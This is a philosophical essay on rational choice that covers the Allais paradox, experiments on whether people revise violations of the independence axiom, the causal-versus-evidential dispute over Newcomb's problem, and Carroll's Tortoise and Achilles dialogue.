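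In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021) examine the structure of Savage's reasoning in light of the philosopher John Broome's criticism of arguments that take for granted that people can meet the requirements of rationality by reasoning. They conclude that Savage's reasoning survives this criticism, but that it doesn't support the view that behavioural scientists can identify and counteract errors in other people's choices. That seems right. Savage had a reason to call his choices mistaken because he accepted the principle they broke, and someone who has never accepted it may not have that reason.

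### Keeping both choices

Allais did not think that people who take A and D are making a mistake. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, stresses that Allais offered the gambles as an argument about how "the rational man" would choose, although later economists have often used them only to show that expected utility describes real people badly. Mongin adds that Allais cared less about whether particular choices are rational than about whether the person making them is. If we already have grounds for thinking someone rational, her choices are evidence of what rationality permits. Savage's first answers would then count against his axiom, since he was as well qualified as anyone to be considered rational.

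In *A history of the Allais paradox*, Heukelom (2014) thinks that Allais and Savage failed to find common ground because Allais treated an axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute directly, while Savage worked with general characterisations that he didn't expect to fit every observed choice. This account is compatible with Mongin's if Allais wanted to observe how sensible people choose after careful thought. The two men could agree about what Savage had chosen in Paris and still disagree about whether his choice was evidence against the axiom or was itself a mistake.

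The philosopher Lara Buchak has since developed an exact rule for choosers who take A and D. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person may care about how a gamble's possible outcomes are spread out as well as about each outcome on its own. Her rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Different people can have different functions. For a cautious person, the weight might be the square of the chance. Suppose she values nothing at 0, $500,000 at 10 and $2,500,000 at 15:

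A: 10
B: 0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × 5 = 9.851
C: 0.11² × 10 = 0.121
D: 0.10² × 15 = 0.15

She takes A and D. If she used the chances themselves as weights instead of their squares, she would be maximising expected utility. The values would then be 10, 10.4, 1.1 and 1.5, so she would take B and D.

This person can understand Savage's table perfectly without changing her mind. She will say that tickets 12 to 100 do matter, because in the first choice they help to make A completely safe, while in the second no option is safe. She rejects Savage's assumption that she should consider the tickets separately.

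In Yudkowsky's version of the paradox, someone with these preferences may spend two cents flipping a switch and end up where she started. If she foresees that she will pay to reverse her first move, she can avoid this by not paying to make it. But then she keeps an arrangement she likes less than another she could have, because she can't trust herself to stick to the better one. A defender of independence will see this as a sign that her standard is faulty, while she may accept it for the sake of security. This is a real disagreement about rationality, and the two sides can argue about it, because both care about outcomes and chances but differ over how to combine them.

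### Preaching the axiom

Savage is only one person, and an unusual one. In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa suggested testing whether people regard a violation as irrational by showing it to them and seeing whether they regret it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports that only a handful of experiments since then have examined whether people break the axioms by mistake or on purpose.

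An earlier test had favoured Allais. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make choices of Allais's kind. They then gave those who had broken Savage's principle an argument for obeying it, and gave those who had obeyed it Allais's argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. The choices were hypothetical, and the sample was too small for much statistical analysis.

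Nearly half a century later, experimenters at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people, who could win real money. Like Savage, they described each gamble using numbered tickets, and tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option a person chose. At first, 87 people obeyed the sure-thing principle and 60 broke it. After reading the opposing argument and choosing again, 86 obeyed it and 61 broke it.

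The total stayed stable even though many people switched. Of the 60 people who read Savage's argument, 32 (53 per cent) switched to obeying the principle. Of the 87 who read Allais's argument, 31 (36 per cent) switched to his pattern of choices. At first, violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, in which people take the risk in the first pair and play safe in the second. By the end, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse. The experimenters concluded that Allais was right and that it can be reasonable to break the principle. But nobody had read an argument for the reverse pattern, which partly explains why so few people ended up with it.

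The strongest evidence on Savage's side comes from *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022), which tested whether people accept the axioms before anyone criticises their choices. The experimenters showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, a series of rules in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, people decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. They then chose among actual lotteries that the experimenters had picked to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each choice that conflicted with a rule they had accepted, and could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Any of these decisions might determine their pay.

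In the abstract, 83 per cent of people accepted the independence axiom. Of those, 75 per cent later broke it at least once. They could then reconsider each of the 96 violations, and they changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 34 per cent of cases, dropped the axiom in 16 per cent, and left the conflict as it was in 47 per cent.

Another of the six axioms in the experiment applies to Abby's case. It requires someone who takes a lottery from a menu of three to also take it from a menu containing only that lottery and one of the others. People who accepted this axiom broke it 63 times. They changed their choices to fit it in 78 per cent of those cases and dropped the axiom in only 2 per cent. Most people seem to treat a lapse like Abby's as a mistake once they see it, but they are much less sure about Allais's choices.

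Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the revisions as corrections of mistakes, though they warn against concluding that every violation is a mistake. Across all six axioms, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of violations and dropped the axiom in only 13 per cent. This supports Savage on the axioms in general, but less so on independence, where people changed their choices to fit the axiom in only about a third of cases.

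### Argument or pressure?

A person who changes her answer may have been persuaded by an argument, or she may have deferred to someone who seemed to know better. Deference is hard to rule out in the Osnabrück results, because many people moved towards Savage after reading his argument and many moved towards Allais after reading his. At least some of them may have taken the argument as a hint that they should have chosen differently.

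The experimenters reply that pure compliance would have produced the same rate of switching for both arguments, whereas 53 per cent of those who read Savage's argument switched and 36 per cent of those who read Allais's did. They also cite a later experiment in which people who saw both arguments switched about as often as people who saw only one. The difference in rates suggests that the content of the arguments mattered, but equal pressure could still account for part of each figure. The two groups had also made different choices beforehand, so they may not have been equally willing to change.

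Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to reduce the pressure by confronting people with a rule they had accepted themselves, so that they were in effect advising themselves. They also included the opposite of each axiom, which people would accept too if they accepted any rule put in front of them. The opposite of independence implies, absurdly, that someone who prefers a dog to a cat should prefer an 11 per cent chance of a cat to an 11 per cent chance of a dog. In the laboratory, only 14 per cent accepted it. When the experimenters repeated this part of the study online with 500 people, 75 per cent accepted independence and 25 per cent accepted its opposite.

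The rows below cover only people who had accepted a rule and then broken it.

| Rule | Violations | Left the conflict alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

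Online, people who had accepted the absurd rule revised their choices to fit it just as often as people who had accepted independence. In the laboratory, those who had accepted independence did so more often, but there were only 29 violations of the absurd rule, and the difference was not statistically significant. People clearly find independence more attractive than its opposite at first sight, but the revisions are much weaker evidence that its merits changed anyone's mind. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that online participants tend to be less attentive, and those who understood the instructions worse were more likely to accept the absurd rule, so some of these revisions may be little more than noise.

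The online study also tested whether people stop to reflect before giving a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their lotteries to fit independence in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. Those who scored above average changed their lotteries in 27 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 30 per cent. People who changed their lotteries made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. If the argument for independence were compelling, we might expect it to convince the more reflective people. But the quick revisers may just have been sure of what they wanted. One participant said that the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest to make, which suggests that some people use an axiom to settle a question on which they have no firm view.

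Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. If Ruth doesn't understand a tax form and her accountant tells her she has filled it in wrongly, she has a good reason to change it. Someone who changes her answer about a gamble because she trusts economists may also be weighing a reason, though not the one that persuaded Savage. Someone who changes her answer only to avoid looking foolish has no reason to think the new answer is better.

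One way to tell these people apart is to give them a new problem. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) describes an experiment by Donnell and DuCharme on people who were too cautious in revising probabilities. They did the task perfectly once they were told the correct answer, but their learning did not carry over when the task changed. Neither the Osnabrück experimenters nor Nielsen and Rehbeck gave the people who revised their choices a new pair of gambles to see whether they would apply the axiom unprompted. Someone who had understood Savage's table should be able to draw one up for different prizes, while someone who had only taken a hint would probably make Allais's choices again.

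People who keep their choices are just as hard to interpret. On Gilboa's test, they are rational if they stand by their choices after someone has explained the violation. But some may not have followed the explanation, and others may have been too tired or bored to change anything. Abby's result would also depend, oddly, on how many procedures for choosing among the lotteries Gilboa offered her. If he offered four, she would stand by the 8 per cent chance of $100 and pass as rational, but if he offered two, she would regret it and fail.

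## Causal and evidential decision theorists in Newcomb's problem

Ruth compared the Amber and Violet tickets by multiplying each prize by its probability. The odds were printed on the tickets, and her choice gave her no new evidence about them. When a person's choice is evidence about what she will get, people who maximise expected utility disagree about which probabilities to use. The standard example is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

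In Newcomb's problem, a person may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. The predictor is usually right, and she knows all this.

Philosophers are divided over Newcomb's problem. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31 per cent of the 931 respondents favoured taking two boxes and 21 per cent favoured taking one. Most of the others said they did not know the problem well enough or had not made up their minds. Only 15 said there was no fact of the matter.

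### One rule, two sets of probabilities

An evidential decision theorist weights each outcome by its probability given that she performs the act. A causal decision theorist divides the possibilities into states that her act cannot affect, such as "the box is full" and "the box is empty", and weights each outcome by the probability of its state, whatever she does:

evidential value of an act = sum over states of P(state, given the act) × u(act in that state)
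causal value of an act = sum over states of P(state) × u(act in that state)

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works out the evidential values for a predictor that is right nine times in ten:

One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
Both boxes: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

For the causal values, let *p* be the probability that the opaque box is full:

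One box: 1,000,000*p*
Both boxes: 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

For a causal theorist, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the probability that the opaque box contains $1 million. They would therefore take both even if the predictor had never been wrong. An evidential theorist would take only the opaque box if the predictor were right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, assuming it is equally reliable about people who take one box and people who take both.

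Both theorists want money, believe the same things about the boxes and can check each other's calculations. They also agree that people who take one box usually leave richer. In everyday life they make the same choices, because an act that brings about a good outcome is normally also evidence of it. They disagree about when a good outcome counts in favour of an act. The causal theorist thinks the act must help to bring the outcome about, while the evidential theorist thinks it is enough for the act to be evidence of it.

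The alphabetical chooser could make either choice, depending on how the options are worded. Offered "Leave the thousand" and "Take both boxes", it would leave the thousand, and a predictor that knew its rule would have put the million in the opaque box. But it would not be agreeing with the evidential theorists, since it would have ignored both what its choice would cause and what its choice was evidence of.

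### Gum, ice cream and the tickle defence

Causal theorists have their own favourite case, in which following the evidence seems foolish. In Yudkowsky's version, 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10 per cent of people who don't. A second study finds that a gene causes both the abscesses and the chewing, and that gum protects against the abscesses.

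| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Have the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lack the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum improves a person's chances whether or not she has the gene. But her friends would be alarmed to hear that she had started chewing it, and on a simple evidential calculation, she should abstain.

Some evidential theorists reply with the tickle defence, which holds that their rule, properly applied, would let her chew. Huttegger illustrates it with someone whose little finger tickles if, and only if, the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has checked her finger, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so she may as well take the extra thousand. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational person always has something like a tickle, because whatever makes her choice predictable must work through her beliefs and desires. If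 she knows what these are, her choice gives her no further evidence, so on this view she can chew gum but should also take both boxes.

If Eells were right, causal theorists could win the argument using the evidential theorists' own rule. Brian Skyrms found a difficulty by modelling deliberation step by step. Suppose someone keeps leaning further towards whichever act has the higher evidential value at the time. Suppose also that her choice gives less evidence about the box as she becomes surer of it. If she starts undecided, she leans towards one box. As she becomes surer, the probability of the million given one box gets closer to its probability given two. When the difference has shrunk to 0.001, the expected gain from taking one box is 0.001 × $1,000,000, which equals the $1,000 she would give up. She stops there, almost certain to take one box. If she had started almost certain to take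 both, she would have become even more certain.

Huttegger changes one of this model's assumptions and finds plausible forms of deliberation that lead evidential theorists to take both boxes. He says the two theories still conflict when a person expects not to be fully effective as an agent. Reconciling the theories in this way might not satisfy people who take one box, though. Someone who is more confident that they should take one box to get the million than that evidential theory is right could give up the theory instead.

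Many people who take one box may never have followed the evidential rule. Yudkowsky gave four friends Newcomb's problem and a reversed version in which they unknowingly drink one of two sodas. One soda gives them an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream and wins them a million dollars, and the other makes them crave vanilla and wins them nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. If 90 per cent of chocolate-eaters drank the winning soda and 90 per cent of vanilla-eaters drank the other, eating chocolate has an evidential value of $900,000 and eating vanilla $101,000, the same figures as for one box and two boxes. Three of the friends took one box in Newcomb's problem, and all three chose vanilla. Yudkowsky admits that the sample is small, but their answers show that someone can want to take one box without treating every correlation as a reason.

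### "Why aren't you rich?"

*Riches and Rationality* introduces the best-known argument for taking one box with a conversation between two contestants. Chloe took both boxes, and Erica took only one. Chloe tells Erica that Erica would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both, whatever the prediction was. Erica agrees, and asks why Chloe isn't rich if she is so smart.

Erica and Chloe both accept that people who take one box foreseeably end up richer. To conclude that taking one box is rational, Erica also has to assume that a choice is rational if the people who make it foreseeably do better. Chloe can reply that people who avoid gum foreseeably live longer, even though avoiding it does them no good. If Erica would chew gum herself, she has to qualify her assumption.

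Yudkowsky quotes several earlier replies to Erica's question. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper said that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Erica can accept this in general. If a billionaire paid people to believe that the sky is green, people would get rich by holding a false belief. But to apply the point to Newcomb's problem, Gibbard and Harper have to assume that taking one box is irrational, which Erica denies. Their reply lets Chloe keep her view but gives Erica no reason to adopt it.

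Gibbard and Harper also argue from a premise that evidential theorists accept. In their example, people look inside the opaque box before deciding whether to take the thousand as well. Of a million people, 10,000 find a million dollars, and all but 100 of these leave the thousand behind. If being rich showed that a choice was rational, it would be rational to leave the thousand. But someone who can see the million already knows she has it, so taking the thousand as well is rational even by the evidential rule. An evidential theorist who relies on Erica's argument has to explain why it works only when the box is closed.

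This argument has no force against Yudkowsky, who thinks a good decision theory would have her leave the thousand. He objects that Gibbard and Harper find this absurd only by the standards of the theories they already hold. If people rejected every new theory that disagreed with their current one about a particular choice, they could never change theories.

David Lewis, who also favoured two boxes, concludes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that a predictor who announces his scheme cannot do to evidential theorists what Newcomb's predictor does to causal ones. Once people believe that he has rewarded a certain choice in advance, making that choice is excellent evidence of having the reward, so the evidential rule recommends it. Both sides can accept this reasoning. It prevents Chloe from answering with a reversed case of this kind, but it doesn't show that she chose badly. An evidential theorist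 may count this resistance to exploitation as a merit of her rule, while a causal theorist will say that it just follows from treating good news as a reason to act.

The philosopher James Joyce's 1999 version of Newcomb's problem replaces the boxes with a bank account. On Friday, a psychologist deposits a million dollars in someone's account if he thinks she will refuse a thousand-dollar bill on Monday. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, praises this version because it makes clear that refusing the bill does not put money in the account.

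Joyce's Rachel takes the $1,000 bill and his Irene refuses it. When Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich, Rachel says the psychologist knew she was the sort of person who takes the money. There was no million in her account, so $1,000 was the most she could get. She admits she wishes she were more like Irene, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not approving of her choice. Irene can agree about what was in each account without agreeing that a fair comparison must give them both the same balance, because she thinks the connection between refusing and being rich is itself a reason to refuse.

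A fictional tour in *Newcomb University* makes Rachel's position look worse. A character called Causey puts fingers into devices that look and behave like electrical outlets, but stops touching the ones upstairs after learning that those really are ordinary outlets. To the visitor, Causey's behavior looks like self-punishment. A causal theorist will say that it matters whether touching a device causes the shock, even if shocks follow just as reliably in both cases. The story makes that harder to believe, but it does not give Rachel a premise she has to accept.

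*Richness and rationality* concludes that the argument from riches leads to deadlock, and reports that Lewis also thought it failed to settle the debate. This seems right, though the deadlock isn't complete. The open box case is a serious problem for evidential theorists who use the argument, and the gum case is a problem for anyone who uses it without qualification.

### Looking for a fair contest

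Yudkowsky agrees with Rachel that some contests are unfair, such as the Alphabetical Box, in which a parent could save her daughter only by alphabetising. He therefore proposes judging agents only on decision-determined problems, in which the only thing about an agent that affects the outcome is what she decides, or would decide, at some point in the problem.

Nozick's original version fails this test because of a footnote in which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to decide by flipping a coin. Without the footnote, the problem passes, because Rachel's poverty depends only on her being someone who takes both boxes.

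Causal theorists do as well as anyone can on a narrower class of problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent actually does. Newcomb's problem falls outside this class because the predictor responds to the agent's choice before she makes it. Yudkowsky's agent Gloria, designed for the wider class, takes one box and eats vanilla. She also leaves the thousand behind when she can see that the other box contains the million.

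A causal theorist who thought about the problem early enough would like to be Gloria. If she expects to face the predictor tomorrow and can rewrite her decision procedure today, she will make herself take one box, because the change will cause the predictor to put in the million. Her procedure is reflectively inconsistent because following it leads her to replace it. Yudkowsky says that everyone, including Joyce, agrees about this.

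Yudkowsky claims to have shown only that causal decision theorists will wish they had a different procedure, not that their theory is irrational or that Gloria is more rational. He leaves the reader to decide how much this wish matters. His caution is justified, because he excused the parent in the Alphabetical Box for the same inconsistency. His reason was that the being there responded to how she chose, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people choose. So the criticism of Rachel depends on whether decision-determined problems are the fair ones.

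A causal theorist can say that they are not, because the purpose of making decisions is to bring about good effects, and a predictor who pays people for being disposed to decide a certain way is like a billionaire who pays them for their beliefs. Yudkowsky replies with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A selfish traveller stranded in the desert promises to reward a driver for taking her home. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue would cost the driver $20 and the reward would be $100. The traveller cannot lie convincingly, and she knows that she will have no reason to pay once she is home. The driver can tell that she won't pay, so he leaves her in the desert.

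The driver just wants his $100 and isn't trying to reward irrationality, and people judge one another's trustworthiness in this way all the time. That makes it harder to dismiss Newcomb's problem as a trick. But a causal theorist can agree that being trustworthy is beneficial and still deny that someone who cares only about money has a reason to hand over the $100 after the rescue. Yudkowsky has shown that the two standards conflict in ordinary life, but not which of them is right.

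### A blind spot that opens at seven o'clock

Yudkowsky compares the causal theorist with Abby, who kept her rule for menus of exactly four options when she considered four procedures but not when she considered two. Suppose the predictor fills the box at seven and the causal theorist chooses at eight. At six, she will agree to become someone who takes one box, but at half past seven she will say it is too late, since nothing she does can now put money in the box. She will agree that she would do better to be a person who changes her mind at half past seven, but will say it is too late to become that person too.

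Yudkowsky raises the stakes to test how firmly people hold this view. In his version, a black hole is heading for Earth. The transparent box contains a device with a 5 per cent chance of deflecting it, and the opaque box is either empty or contains a device with a 99 per cent chance. An onlooker begs the causal theorist to take only the opaque box. The theorist takes both, though he regrets, for humanity's sake, that he did not consider the problem earlier.

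The comparison with Abby is not quite fair, because her answer changes with the number of procedures on the list, which has nothing to do with what any of them would earn. The causal theorist's answer changes because something that matters by her standard has changed. Her decision can affect what the predictor does if she makes it at six, but not at half past seven. She no more has a blind spot than someone who would want a vaccine before catching a disease but not afterwards.

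Yudkowsky answers that a late vaccination doesn't work, but people who decide at half past seven to take one box do just as well as people who decided at six. A causal theorist will admit this but deny that the late decision made them rich. Their success counts in favour of deciding late only if we reject her view of how an act must bear on an outcome, which is what she and Irene already disagreed about.

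Even an argument at six may achieve less than Yudkowsky thinks. He says that a causal theorist who can make binding resolutions will turn herself entirely into Gloria. But by her own standard, a resolution at six can affect only predictions made after six. If another predictor examined her last year and has already filled its box, she has no reason to resolve to take only that box, so she will take both boxes from that predictor and one from the predictor that makes its prediction after six.

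Yudkowsky thinks that after seven, the onlooker's only hope is that the causal theorist has other intuitions that conflict with her theory. One is Abby's principle that a wise agent should never do worse for having more options. The causal theorist does worse because she can take both boxes, and beforehand she would pay to lose that option. But the principle is weaker here than it was for Abby, because the predictor responds to what the causal theorist would do with her options.

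### What a test of success would measure

Greene wants to settle such disputes by results. He thinks a decision theorist should test a theory as a pharmacist tests a drug, but with thought experiments. An experimenter varies one thing, controls for others and observes what happens. Greene argues that the two sides in Newcomb's problem vary different things.

| What the experimenter varies | What happens to the prediction | Best with the box closed | Best with the box open |
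|---|---|---|---|
| The act | held fixed | both boxes | both boxes |
| The act | left free to match the act, unless the chooser has seen the result | one box | both boxes |
| The decision theory the person uses | responds to the theory | one box | one box |

The rows give the answers of the causal theorist, the evidential theorist and Gloria, in that order. The third experiment also measures causal effects, since using a theory that recommends one box causes an accurate predictor to fill the box. Greene concludes that people can take one box without giving up a causal idea of expected utility, and that the real dispute is whether to test acts or theories.

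This is a clearer way to describe the dispute, because Rachel and Irene can agree about the result in every row. But they can't settle which experiment to follow by running another one. Greene appeals to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both say "heads" or both say "tails". Abstract principles of choice don't favour either word, so people who pick at random win half the time. In practice most people say "heads", and they win more often. Schelling thought that a rule that works this well is rational whatever its justification. Rachel can agree, since if her partner will probably say "heads", saying it herself makes her more likely to win. The example supports paying attention to results, but not testing theories instead of acts.

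Schwarz asks whose results should count in judging a decision theory. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, people should consider what would happen if the theory itself recommended each option. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin a man unless he pays her $1, and he is certain that nothing like this will happen again. According to the theory, he should refuse, because a blackmailer who could predict a refusal would probably not have bothered him. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, but he admits that this isn't much of an objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational and neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

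Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do far better, but those who refuse may come out ahead once we also count how often people get blackmailed. Schwarz accepts that an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime would want to count how often it gets blackmailed. But the best design would then depend on the agent's environment, and a sensible engineer would not build a functional decision theorist in a world where someone punished them.

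Schwarz also suggests getting the same benefits by changing what the agent cares about. In his example, a prisoner called Twinky is under arrest with her clone. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish causal theorist confesses, because this shortens her own sentence whatever the clone does. If Twinky cares equally about both sentences, she can do no better than stay silent. If the clone is silent, silence cuts the total from ten years to two, and if the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Schwarz would therefore build a causal theorist who cares about others. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks the problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

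In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) question more generally whether theories can be judged by success. They argue that "winning" either lets a very wide range of beliefs and decisions count as rational, or relies on an objective that people have no reason to care about without further assumptions. To choose among theories, people also need principles that they don't justify by results. The dispute between Rachel and Irene illustrates this, because they agree that more money is better, but that doesn't settle whether to compare Rachel's winnings with Irene's or with what Rachel would have got by refusing the bill.

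### Does one rule have to be right?

Both theorists assume that a single formula determines which choices are rational. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, rejects this assumption, partly because of a problem with three options. A chooser can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one box, it put all $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

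Whatever she believes about the prediction, the causal values of A and B add up to 100, so at least one of them is worth 50 or more. The causal rule therefore never recommends the envelope. But if she takes a box, it will probably be empty. Spencer thinks that she should take the envelope, and he is equally convinced that people should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If he is right about both, the causal rule gets the envelope case wrong and the evidential rule gets Newcomb's problem wrong.

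Spencer concludes that different quantities can make a choice rational on different occasions, and that the relevant quantity is the best one that can guide the chooser at the time. On this view, Rachel can be right about Newcomb's problem and wrong to apply her formula everywhere. But Irene has little reason to accept this view. She would take the envelope and one box, and a single rule already supports both choices. Spencer's case against that rule also starts from a judgment about Newcomb's problem that she rejects.

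Some of the dispute may be verbal. "If she takes one box, she will probably be a millionaire" and "If she took both, she would have $1,000 more than if she took one" can both be true of the same person. The first sentence treats her choice as evidence of what is in the opaque box, and the second holds the contents fixed. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares blur this difference when they suggest that someone facing an empty box would get a million dollars by taking it alone, since he thinks that in ordinary English she would get nothing.

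The two sides also sometimes answer different questions. If Rachel, a causal decision theorist, were building a machine to face a predictor who had not yet examined it, she would build one that takes one box. So would Irene, an evidential decision theorist. They disagree only about what to do once the predictor has set up the boxes.

If we resolve these ambiguities and ban the word "rational", as Chalmers's test requires, Rachel still takes both boxes and Irene still takes one. Each would advise anyone in the same position to choose as she does. They have what Gibbard calls a disagreement in plan. They therefore still have something to argue about, unlike Ruth and the Namers, who agreed about what to buy.

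It is harder to say what would make one of them correct. Opening the boxes can't settle it, because they already agree about what they will probably find. Spencer thinks that whether a choice is rational ultimately depends on facts about value, but he points out that the rational option need not be the one that is actually best. Suppose a chooser knows that the middle of three boxes contains $9 and that one of the other two contains $10 while the other is empty, but she can't tell which is which. She should take the $9, although she knows that another box contains more. Irene might use this case to argue that the best option given the contents of the boxes is not always the rational one. Rachel will reply that this chooser doesn't know which option is best, whereas a chooser in Newcomb's problem knows that taking both boxes is better whatever they contain.

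If there are facts about rationality that don't depend on anyone's plans, Rachel or Irene may be mistaken and have no way to find out, because their evidence would consist largely of judgments about which choices are absurd, and they disagree about those judgments. If there are no such facts, neither has a false belief about them, but each still has to decide which boxes to take. Yudkowsky notes that if lives were at stake, people who agreed about everything else might still hope to persuade each other by argument.

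Lewis (1979) argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoners face two Newcomb problems side by side. If Twinky is a prisoner whose partner is her clone, her choice is evidence of what the clone will do but cannot affect it. Someone who would stay silent in Twinky's place but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem must find a relevant difference between the cases or change one of her answers. Rachel, the causal decision theorist, would tell Twinky to confess, and Irene, the evidential decision theorist, would tell her to stay silent. Twinky could understand both arguments.

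## Reasoners who accept the premises but will not draw the conclusion

Rachel and Irene disagree about Newcomb's problem because each relies on a premise that the other rejects. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue published in the journal *Mind* in 1895, the Tortoise accepts every premise he is offered and still won't draw the conclusion. Philosophers now regard the dialogue as a classic. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction to it, report that nobody responded to it in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a paradox he published the year before.

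### The Tortoise and the notebook

The Tortoise takes a piece of reasoning from Euclid:

A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

He asks Achilles to treat him as a reader who accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows, and to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing link:

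C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants C once Achilles writes it in his notebook, but he still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another "if" statement, which a reader might also fail to see is true, so Achilles writes it down as D: "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise grants D and asks for E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise tells him there are several million to come.

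The Tortoise starts with two premises, A and B, and needs to get from them to Z. Achilles adds C, which makes three premises, and then D, which makes four. Each new premise states that the earlier ones are enough, but the Tortoise can then ask whether the longer list is enough. Achilles's mistake was to agree at the start that a reader who accepts A and B need not accept Z until he also accepts C, when A and B were already enough.

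By the end, the notebook contains over a thousand true statements, but no inferences have taken place in it. The Tortoise does make inferences. He says that if he hasn't granted E, he needn't grant Z, and he concludes that he needn't grant Z yet. To conclude this, he has to infer the second half of an "if" statement from the whole statement and its first half, which is the step he refuses to take about the triangle. He is a capable reasoner who is teasing Achilles. Something that was unable to take that step could not defend its refusal.

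### Accepting a statement and following a rule

In this step, which logicians call modus ponens, one infers "Q" from "If P, then Q" and "P". Carroll's dialogue shows that believing that modus ponens is a good rule cannot replace following it.

Following a rule also does not require any belief about it. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, give the example of an old mechanical calculator, which adds by a rule built into its gears but not written down anywhere inside it. They suggest that people are similar. Our ancestors inferred particular facts from general ones for millions of years before the Greeks began to write down principles of logic.

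Someone who follows modus ponens can reject a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. If a reader of Euclid measures the triangle and finds that one side is longer, she may decide that B was false. She has still responded to the connection between the statements, because she has seen that she can't accept A and B and also trust her ruler. The Tortoise doubts nothing he has granted, yet he feels no pressure to accept the conclusion or give up a premise.

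This makes it questionable whether the Tortoise has really granted C. Suppose a woman agrees that if it rains, the match is off, and agrees that it is raining, but has no idea whether the match is off. If she did this every time, we would suspect that she didn't understand the word "if". On this view, nobody can accept C while entirely failing to follow modus ponens. That would not help Achilles, who would only learn that he had failed one step earlier, because the Tortoise had said yes to the sentence without believing what it means.

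### Ann, who wants a warm room

The philosopher James Dreier gave the Tortoise a practical counterpart, Ann, in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997). Ann wants an end and knows the means to it, but she doesn't apply the means-end rule, which is roughly that if you want something and believe an act will get it, you have a reason to do the act. Suppose she wants her bedroom to be warm and knows that shutting the window would warm it. Nothing stops her and she has no objection to shutting it, but she doesn't see that she has a reason to.

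Many philosophers follow David Hume in thinking that a person's reasons depend on her desires, and they may suppose that Ann lacks a desire. So we could give her a desire to do whatever will satisfy her desires. Shutting the window would then satisfy both this desire and her desire for warmth. But Ann will shut it for the sake of the new desire only if she treats the fact that an act would satisfy a desire as a reason to do it, and she doesn't. A third desire, to do whatever will satisfy the second, would not help her either, just as adding premises to his notebook does not help Achilles.

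A cruder remedy would be to give her an urge to shut windows. She would then shut this one, but she would also shut it in August, when she wanted the room cool. The urge would change what she does without giving her the means-end rule.

Dreier concludes that the rule can't get its authority from a desire, because no desire gives a person a reason for anything unless she already follows the rule. In his view, a person must follow it to have any reasons at all. This seems right, but it gives Ann no reason to start following the rule. It is also open to Korsgaard's reply that someone who is never guided by the rule has only wishes, not ends. If so, Ann is as hard to imagine as a person who accepts "if" statements and never infers anything from them.

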